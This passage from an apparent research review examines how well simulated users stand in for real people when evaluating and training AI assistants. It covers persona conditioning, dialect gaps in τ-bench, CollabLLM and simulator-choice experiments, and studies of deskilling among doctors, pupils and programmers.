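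To test whether this helps in judging a tutor, the researchers had GPT-4.1 decide which of the tutor's sentences had influenced the student's next attempt and whether the student had applied them correctly. They then measured how well simulated students distinguished cases where real students used the advice more from cases where they used it less. Given one case of each kind, the best fine-tuned simulator would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. For correct use of the advice, the prompted models scored only 51% to 58%, where chance is 50%.

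A course team could therefore use such a simulator to find comments that students are likely to ignore or misapply, and rewrite them before the next class sees them. All the comments came from a single tutor, so the study doesn't show that simulated students could be used to choose between two tutors. The code comparison tested one attempt at a time, starting from a real student's history, so it doesn't show how realistic a simulated student would be over a whole problem.

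## Can persona descriptions reproduce the variety of real users?

Fine-tuning made simulated programming students resemble their class far more than it made them resemble any individual student. Evaluators without records for fine-tuning often try to get variety from persona conditioning, which means putting a description of a different person in the simulator's prompt for each session. The description may be a few demographic facts, a list of habits, or a long profile drawn from one person's own words. The first two have given unreliable results. Profiles have done better, although most of the evidence concerns how people write and answer questions rather than how well they work with an AI.

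### Averages, spread and group differences

A set of personas has to reproduce real users' average behavior, the differences between groups and the spread within each group. Suppose real insurance clerks accept 40% of an assistant's wrong advice on average, with experienced clerks accepting 30% and new ones 50%. Some new clerks accept nearly everything, while others check nearly everything. Simulated clerks could match the 40% average while all behaving alike. They could also match the 20-point difference between the groups while the new clerks all behaved alike.

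An evaluator who checks only the average may choose the wrong system. In a hypothetical example, 80% of customers write in the standard form of a language and 20% in a dialect.

| | Success with standard speakers | Success with dialect speakers | Real average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 78% | 48% | 72% | 72% |
| Assistant B | 72% | 67% | 71% | 71% |

The simulator gets both averages exactly right, so the evaluator picks A, even though its success rate with dialect speakers is 19 percentage points lower than B's. If the simulated customers all write alike, the evaluator can't find this gap by breaking down their results. Researchers studying real people could also miss the gap if they reported only the average.

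### Dialect, age and country in τ-bench

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether a single simulated customer with no persona represented different groups equally well. Their American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They recruited about 40 people for each combination of dialect and age group, but found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 and over. They also recruited about 40 people aged 18 to 34 in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria.

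| Age of American participants | Agent's success, Standard American English | Agent's success, AAVE | Calibration error in points, Standard American English | Calibration error in points, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The agent succeeded on 50.0% of the same tasks with simulated customers, which is almost exactly its rate with speakers of Standard American English and over 10 points above its rate with AAVE speakers. The calibration error of 11.7 is also close to the roughly 9 points expected even of a perfect simulator, while 20.3 is well above it.

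The dialect difference is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English (p < 0.001). But because they selected participants by race and dialect together, the study can't show whether wording caused the difference.

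The gap grows from 8 points in the youngest group to 12 in the middle one and 19 in the oldest. The evidence for this growth is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The smallest group, whose members did four tasks each, produced only about 88 conversations, and the 11-point increase from youngest to oldest has a margin of error of roughly 17 points.

Differences between countries were smaller. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with participants in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, with calibration errors of 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. The differences in success were not statistically significant (all p > 0.49), but with about 160 conversations per country, the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 or 10 points.

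Speakers of the two American dialects wrote messages of nearly the same average length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and were polite about equally often. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of tasks with speakers of the other dialect. A persona that matched each group's message length and politeness would probably have missed whatever caused these errors.

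### Adding a country or a list of habits

Seshadri and colleagues then gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, barely changed for Nigerians (up 0.5) and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. With these personas, the agent succeeded 55.6% of the time for India, 51.1% for Kenya and 47.8% for Nigeria, all higher than its success rates with real people from those countries.

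The Indian persona improved calibration even though it moved the average further from the human figure of 46.2%. This can happen because the researchers sorted the 18 tasks into new difficulty bins after each change of prompt. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 tasks changed bins. That instruction reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. With so few tasks, some of these changes could be noise.

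Zhou and colleagues turned their findings about real customers into instructions for GPT-5 mini, which then played the customer in 50 τ-bench tasks. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Ordinary prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
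| Words written in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of request or approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the customer less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But it also roughly doubled how often the customer expressed uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate. The model used fewer emotional words despite the instruction to show frustration.

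Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the index comes from the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. That score depends partly on rare words, so a change from 1.3% to 0.7% of turns can lower it considerably. The rise in calibration error is more worrying. The experiment tested only one prompt on one small model and gave every customer the same habits. It therefore shows the difficulty of correcting the average customer with instructions, but provides little evidence about whether individual personas could reproduce variety.

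### Exaggerated obedience to instructions

Models can also overact a persona. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "directive amplification" and studied it in τ-bench, where many scripts tell the customer how to behave as well as what to ask for. When a script described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o only said it was really upset.

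To measure the effect of the instructions about behaviour, Zhu and colleagues removed them and kept the facts of each task. The average message from GPT-5 mini shrank from 1,218 characters to 514, and its rate of frustration words fell from 16.7% to 2.1%. For GPT-4o the rate hardly changed, from 1.2% to 0.9%. The same written persona produces different customers depending on which model plays it, so researchers can't safely compare an agent's scores from tests that used different models as the customer.

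Removing the instructions also raised the agent's average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, though it made almost no difference on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that the instructions had made the retail tasks artificially difficult. But overacting doesn't explain the increase well. The largest rise, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o, which had barely exaggerated by their measures, while success with GPT-5 mini rose by less than 2 points. Perhaps customers who insist on something are harder to serve, as they may be in a real shop. No people played the customers in this experiment, so it can't show which version was more realistic.

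### How groups can be both flattened and exaggerated

Survey researchers have more evidence about variety, because they can compare simulated answers with those of thousands of people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes too little variation in simulated samples as a consistent finding. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues showing that simulation reduces diversity within a group. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers came close to survey averages but varied less than people's answers. The simulation also sometimes reversed the relationship between a personal characteristic and an answer.

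Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models also exaggerate how much groups differ. They gave four models the demographic details of real participants in an American survey and an international one, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. Their measure, η² (eta squared), is the share of all variation in the answers that lies between groups:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

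Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

Flattening within groups can produce this result by itself. In an invented example, two groups of equal size rate their trust in an assistant from 0 to 100.

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
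| People | 48 and 52 | 20 | 1% |
| Simulation with the right averages but too little spread | 48 and 52 | 2 | 50% |
| Simulation with too little spread and too large a difference | 40 and 60 | 5 | 80% |

All three rows have an overall average of 50. In the second row, the groups are no further apart than among people, but answers within each group are nearly identical, so you can almost predict someone's answer from their group. In the third row, the groups are also further apart than among people.

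Chen and colleagues found evidence of the second problem too. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical simulated gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. On one question about the government's responsibility to provide for people, the real gap between education levels was under 5 points, but the simulated gap was 74. In half of the American comparisons, the simulated answers also made the wrong group the most extreme. An evaluator who relied on these simulations could design an assistant to give extra help to users who don't need it.

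Part of the exaggeration may come from the method. In one of the two prompts, the researchers asked the model to predict a specific person's answer. The best guess is the most common answer among similar people, so even a model that accurately represented the spread of answers would produce too little variation. However, the exaggeration remained when the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead. They also simulated only about 100 people per question. With so few people, seven political groups would produce an η² of about 6% by chance even if they did not differ. The typical excess in the American survey was only 3 to 10 points, so chance may account for some of it, but not for a figure like 67%.

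Demographic details also added little information about individuals. A table of the most common answers among real people with the same details correctly predicted 59% of individual answers in the American survey, and no model did better. In the international survey, the table correctly predicted 39% of answers and the best model 28%.

Such personas can still be useful for some purposes despite these errors. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did, but their average answers ranked 22 questions in roughly the same order as people's did (a correlation of 0.71). They also correctly predicted the direction of group differences for three of the four characteristics tested. A developer could use personas like these to guess which groups to compare, then recruit people to measure the difference.

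Simulated users also exaggerate differences between groups when they act as well as answer questions. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tests AI systems that guide users through tasks in virtual worlds. Among people, task success was 50.0% in the less skilled group and 79.3% in the more skilled one. The gap was more than twice as large among simulated users, at 25.0% and 100.0%. Simulated users matched people more closely on differences linked to trust. Less trusting people disagreed with the AI 30.1% of the time and more trusting people 8.7%, compared with 36.7% and 9.3% for simulated users. The human data include only 154 classified utterances, but they suggest that a persona described as a novice may fail at things that real novices can do.

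### Profiles drawn from individuals

The best evidence for persona conditioning comes from personas based on detailed records of particular people. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on interviews predicted people's survey answers better than simulations based on demographics. In *SimulatorArena*, individual profiles brought simulated ratings closer to human ones. *Know You First and Be You Better* reports that a simulator trained with profiles inferred from real conversations was more authentic and diverse than the alternatives tested.

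*RealUserSim* tests most directly whether a profile makes a simulated user converse like a particular person. Zhu and colleagues built 7,275 profiles from WildChat conversations. For each user, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 instructions, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, and paired them with examples from the user's messages. Simulated users then pursued the same goals as the people in 600 real conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether the simulated and real users matched.

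| Aspect of the user | Match with the goal only | Match with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Way of sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order of requests | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The average understates the improvement because it includes technical knowledge, which matched almost every time with or without a profile. Across the other four aspects, the match rate rose from about 7% to 33%. The examples seem to matter, since Zhu and colleagues report that instructions without them can turn a user into a caricature.

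Some of the gain may come from information about the test conversations. The researchers removed examples taken from the test conversation but kept the instructions that GPT-4o had written after reading that conversation. Only 70 of the 600 tests used a profile built entirely from other conversations. GPT-4o also played the simulated user and judged the match. It is unclear how often it would match two real conversations by the same person.

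More lifelike writing did not clearly change the agent's scores. When Zhu and colleagues added randomly chosen profiles to τ-bench customers, average success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. But using a different random set of profiles changed a model's score by an average of 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail tasks, so the drops could be due to chance. Some failures were also artificial. A real customer of few words would still know which trips to cancel, but in one airline task, a simulated customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" without naming them, and the agent cancelled four instead of two.

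A collection of individual profiles can represent only the kinds of people who supplied the records. Most WildChat users whose age Zhu and colleagues could establish or infer were young, and only 38 profiles came from people aged 55 or over. An evaluator sampling from this collection would rarely simulate anyone from the age group in which Seshadri and colleagues measured the largest dialect gap. To cover older users, the evaluator would have to recruit some of them to build the profiles and others to check the resulting scores.

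## Do systems trained with simulated partners get better for people?

Developers use simulated users to train assistants as well as to test them. An assistant may practise with the same simulated user many thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever earns a good score with that user. Suppose a simulated insurance clerk answers every question fully and politely. An assistant trained with it may learn to ask five questions about each claim, even though real clerks would lose patience after two. If the developer then tests the assistant with the same simulated clerk, it will still score well. Similarly, the crudest simulator used by Schatzmann and colleagues gave too high a score to the flight-booking strategy trained on it.

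Only a test with people can show whether such training helps them, and few researchers have run one. The results so far are mixed.

### Cooks trained with copies of themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup delivered earns the team 20 points.

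Some of the agents learned through self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go. An opponent's unexpected mistake can only help an agent in those games, but a partner's unexpected move in a shared kitchen can make both players lose points.

Other agents practised with a model of human play. To build it, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, then trained a small model on half of the recordings to copy what the players did. They built a second model from the other half to stand in for people in the tests, so no agent was tested with the model it had practised with.

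The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, they had learned to use only the top one, so they waited for soup from that pot while their partner filled the other.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the model of human play earned more than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as much as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than it had been with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, for instance by stepping out of their way, which the stand-in could not do.

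A model of human play could also hurt an agent's performance. One agent, which planned its moves by predicting its partner's, did well with an exact model of the partner but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong.

The agent trained with the human model may have done better only because its partner's erratic play exposed it to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and later work gives it some support. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that an agent trained with varied kitchens and partners did well with 73 people, although its training partners were self-play agents. *OvercookedV2* (2025) found that the agents from 2019, including the one trained with the human model, still failed in the simplest kitchen when people did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several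 counters. A simulated partner may therefore need to be varied as well as realistic.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied simulated training to language-model assistants. Developers usually reward an assistant for each reply separately, which favours answering at once over asking a question that would lead to a better answer later. CollabLLM instead rewards a reply for the conversation that follows it:

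1. The assistant writes a possible reply.
2. GPT-4o mini, prompted to act as the user, continues the conversation with the assistant for up to two more turns. This happens three times, because the conversation could go in different directions.
3. A program and a language-model judge score each continuation.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

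The score for a conversation is

score = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The task result is, for example, how closely a document matches the one the user wanted. The middle term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The engagement score comes from the judge.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask questions. The table shows one of their trained versions.

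| | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code passing its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement when writing documents (of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The improvements in task performance are small. The trained model solved 33 of 200 math problems and the prompted model solved 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Engagement rose much more, but training had rewarded it directly. GPT-4o mini also played the user in both training and testing, and it was instructed to begin with vague or incomplete requests, which favors an assistant that asks questions.

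The study with people is therefore much better evidence for the method. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowd workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. After at least eight exchanges, the participants rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

| | Original model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

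People also finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% faster than with the model prompted to ask questions. The prompted model tended to ask unnecessary questions. Some participants praised CollabLLM for raising things they had not considered, though one complained that it asked for information they had already given.

These results suggest that training with a role-played user can help real users, but the estimates are imprecise. The percentages are consistent with groups of 61 and 58 people, so the 17.6-point difference in document ratings has a margin of error of about 18 points. The difference in engagement is harder to attribute to chance. The instructions asked participants not to paste in all their notes at once, so they may have held back details much as the simulated users did.

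### Changing only the simulated user

Wu and colleagues did not train an assistant with a different simulator, so their study can't show how much the choice of simulator matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested exactly that. They trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and training strengthens those that earn higher rewards. The tasks, the rewards and the training method stayed the same. Only the simulated user changed:

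- The prompt-only user was a general model told to act as a person with a given goal. Its prompt came from Wu and colleagues.
- The second user had the same prompt, but each conversation opened with a real person's first message from WildChat.
- The persona user also started from a real message, and then followed one of several descriptions, such as an impatient person or a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned user started from a real message too, but had learned to write the later ones from about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM-8b had.

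All four used Qwen2.5 14B as the underlying model. Conversations lasted up to five exchanges, and two other language models then scored the assistant's helpfulness. Each training run took about 100,000 conversations. Human conversations cost $11 each in *SimulatorArena*, so that many would cost $1.1 million. This makes simulated users harder to replace in training than in any other use.

Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat users. Each assistant wrote one reply to each request, and judge models that had not supplied the training rewards checked it against a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant won a comparison if its reply met more of the requirements, and a tie counted as half a win.

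| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Prompt only | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Real first message and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

They then recruited 283 people for writing tasks like those in the CollabLLM study. Two anonymous assistants answered each message side by side. The participant picked the better reply, explained the choice, and continued the conversation from that reply for at least five turns.

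| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the prompt-only user, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the prompt-only user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user to the original, which had no such training, although they still chose the original about two times in five. They did not noticeably prefer the assistant trained with the prompt-only user to the original. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and better at following the context, but some found its responses too long or too literary. Participants found the responses of the assistant trained with the prompt-only user thorough but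 often stiff and full of bullet points.

### Testing each assistant with every simulated user

A developer who tested the assistants only in simulation could have reached a very different conclusion. Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulated user, including a second fine-tuned one that they had not used to train any assistant. This one was fine-tuned on later conversations, mostly with newer chatbots. The scores run from 0 to 100.

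| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with prompt-only user | Trained with real first messages | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
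| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, where all the assistants face the same user. A cooperative user makes every assistant look better. The original assistant, for example, scores 68.5 with the prompt-only user and 60.9 with the fine-tuned one. The gap between the 88.5 in the first row and the 82.5 in the fourth is therefore not evidence that training with the prompt-only user worked better.

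In the first row, the assistants trained with the prompt-only user and the fine-tuned user score almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7. In the three rows where neither assistant was trained with the simulated user, the one trained with the fine-tuned user leads by 4.6, 5.0 and 9.8 points. Testing with the prompt-only user therefore missed a weakness in the assistant trained with it. These leads only roughly measure how much that test favours this assistant, because scores near the top of the scale leave less room for differences.

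The gap between assistants can also grow during a conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with real first messages to the one trained with the fine-tuned user. When they tested both assistants with the fine-tuned user, the second assistant's lead increased in longer conversations. When they tested with the role-played user, the lead stayed about the same, because that user's later messages were no harder to handle than its early ones.

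Suh and colleagues suggest testing across several simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people, but their results only partly support this. Tests with the fine-tuned simulated users correctly favoured the assistant that people preferred. However, they also scored the assistant trained with the prompt-only user about 12 points above the original, an improvement that people did not notice. This is possibly because the models that scored these conversations had also supplied the rewards in training. The assistant could have learned to give responses that those judges score highly, and changing the simulated user would not reveal that. On WildBench, where different judges did the scoring, that assistant's advantage over the original was modest.

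An evaluator should therefore change both the simulated user and the judge. This matters most for public benchmarks, because a company can train its assistant with the benchmark's simulator and gain an advantage over competitors that don't. The organisers could limit this by keeping a second simulator private, preferably one of a different kind. Giving the role-played users personas or real first messages changed the scores less than switching to a fine-tuned user did.

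### Personas, larger models and training without a simulator

Real first messages accounted for most of the improvement among the role-played users, raising the share of WildBench requirements met by 3.0 points. Personas added another 1.1 points. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error.

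Only the fine-tuned user began with real messages. On WildBench, the assistants trained with the fine-tuned and prompt-only users differ by 7.9 points, and real first messages account for 3.0 of those points. The human study can't separate the effect of real first messages from that of fine-tuning, because participants never tried the assistants trained with prompt-only users that were given real first messages or personas.

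Larger models did not make role-played users clearly better training partners. With personas, the assistant met 57.7% of the requirements when the original 14-billion-parameter model played the user, 57.5% with a newer model of the same size and 59.2% with a newer 32-billion-parameter model. Larger fine-tuned users did produce better assistants, which met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements when trained with user models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the human messages. They did not test the largest commercial models as users.

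The researchers also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It read part of a real WildChat conversation and received a reward for its next reply. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, almost the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did slightly better. Still, much of the benefit of fine-tuning the simulated user may come from exposing the assistant to real people's messages, which a developer with enough recordings can do more simply without a simulated user. Participants did not try this assistant either.

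### How far the results apply

The assistant had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. A stronger assistant may already handle terse or confusing users well and gain less from training with them. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant of this size with each simulated user, so some of the differences could be due to chance. That is less likely because they repeated the training with an even smaller assistant and the results ranked in the same order on WildBench.

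The writing tasks may have made the choice of simulator look more important than it usually is. On WildBench, the assistants trained with prompt-only and fine-tuned simulated users differed most in creative writing (12.9 points), role playing (11.8) and editing (10.2), but showed no clear difference in mathematics or programming. An insurance assistant, whose answers are right or wrong, might benefit less from a more realistic training partner.

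WildBench also comes from the same collection of conversations as the fine-tuned user's training data. Suh and colleagues kept the test conversations separate, but the requests still resemble those the fine-tuned user learned from. The human study avoids this problem. Its smaller margins (58.1% rather than 68.4% against the original assistant) are a better guide to what people would notice, at least for writing.

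A fine-tuned simulated user may also become less realistic as training continues, because it learned how people respond to existing chatbots and the assistant gradually becomes less like those chatbots. Suh and colleagues propose simulating only a few turns from a point in a real conversation, which limits how far errors can build up. But an assistant trained to look only one or two turns ahead may not learn to ask questions that only help later. Suh and colleagues also suggest collecting new conversations between people and the partly trained assistant, and retraining the simulated user on them.

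### Why people preferred CollabLLM

The prompt-only simulated user in the later study had nearly the same instructions as CollabLLM's, but only CollabLLM did clearly better with people than the model it started from. Differences in the rewards may explain some of this. Wu and colleagues penalised long conversations and rewarded engagement, and their participants saved time and felt more engaged. Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness as judged by language models, which may have encouraged the thorough but stiff replies that participants described. CollabLLM also started from a larger assistant and used a different model to simulate the user.

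The studies also asked people for different judgments. Each participant in the CollabLLM study worked with one assistant throughout and then rated the result, so a good early question could lead to a better document. Suh and colleagues had participants choose between two replies at every turn, and a complete draft may look better than a question in that comparison. If participants chose the other assistant's reply, they never answered the question.

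Chance may also have contributed, since CollabLLM's advantage in document ratings was no larger than its margin of error, and the confidence interval for the assistant trained with the prompt-only user allows for a small benefit. To find the cause, researchers could train a version of one assistant with each combination of reward and simulated user, then have people use each version for a whole task. They should also have some people write without help and have independent readers score the documents, since neither study shows whether the teams wrote better than people alone.

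### Asking about missing details

In a later experiment, training an assistant with a prompted simulated user clearly benefited people. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before it writes the instructions for an image generator, in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and turned the rest into short requests. The simulated user could see the full description but was instructed to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered. If the request left out four equally important details and the final instructions included three of them, the reward was 0.75.

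In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image better than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. The simulated user's manner may have mattered less here than in the writing tasks, because the reward depended on finding particular facts, such as the colour of a car, which a model and a person can both provide. Even if the simulated user leaked details during training, that would not explain why the assistant also did better with people.

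*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* has the simulated user itself rate each reply and uses those ratings as the assistant's reward. Small assistants trained this way met more WildBench requirements than those rewarded by a separate judge, and the training needed less computing. However, simulated customers in τ-bench were more generous than people on several survey questions. If the simulated user in training is similarly generous, the assistant could learn to repeat behaviour that real users dislike.

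## What happens over repeated sessions

A test that lasts one session misses how people change as they use an assistant over weeks. An insurance clerk may learn that the assistant is usually right about dental claims and often wrong about flood damage, and check its answers accordingly. The clerk may also come to trust it too much, lose skills through lack of practice, or never acquire them.

They can also distort the comparison between the team and the person alone. In an invented continuation of the insurance example, the clerk is worse at spotting errors after six months.

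| Right decisions out of 100 | First week | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 70 | 66 |
| Clerk with AI | 86 | 82 |
| Gain from the AI | 16 | 16 |

The gain is the same, although both scores have fallen. An evaluator needs the scores from the first week to notice the loss. A comparison group of clerks who work without AI throughout would also help, because people improve or get worse for other reasons too.

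### Doctors before and after using AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the system was introduced and three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

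The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists other possible causes, including the season and a different mix of patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In their reply to published letters, they described the study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

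In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention instead of simply getting worse. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and concentrate on others. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if people can no longer cope when the tool is missing or misleading. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI turned off.

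A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss in how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
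| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The part of their improvement that the less experienced doctors seem to have kept is mostly an effect of who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. If each of the seven had done the same share as at the start, the final rate would have been about 30%.

For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The timing also differed, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI.

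In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years through experience alone, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

### Pupils and programmers learning with AI

Experiments on learning can randomly assign people to use AI, which makes cause and effect clearer. In an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version designed to protect learning (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions at one Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

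| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Grades in practice | Grades later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The tutor version gave hints instead of answers, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Its users did far better during practice than pupils without AI but learned no more, so even a harmless assistant can look much more useful during a session than it is afterwards. Pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, so asking them would not have revealed this. The experiment covered one subject at one school, and its four sessions were too few to show whether pupils would have learned to use the chatbot better over a year.

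In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers on a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. A summary by Anthropic, where the research took place, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one.

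Among the AI users, scores differed by how they used the assistant. Twelve mainly had the AI write or fix their code, and averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or only asked about concepts, and averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who was more eager to learn.

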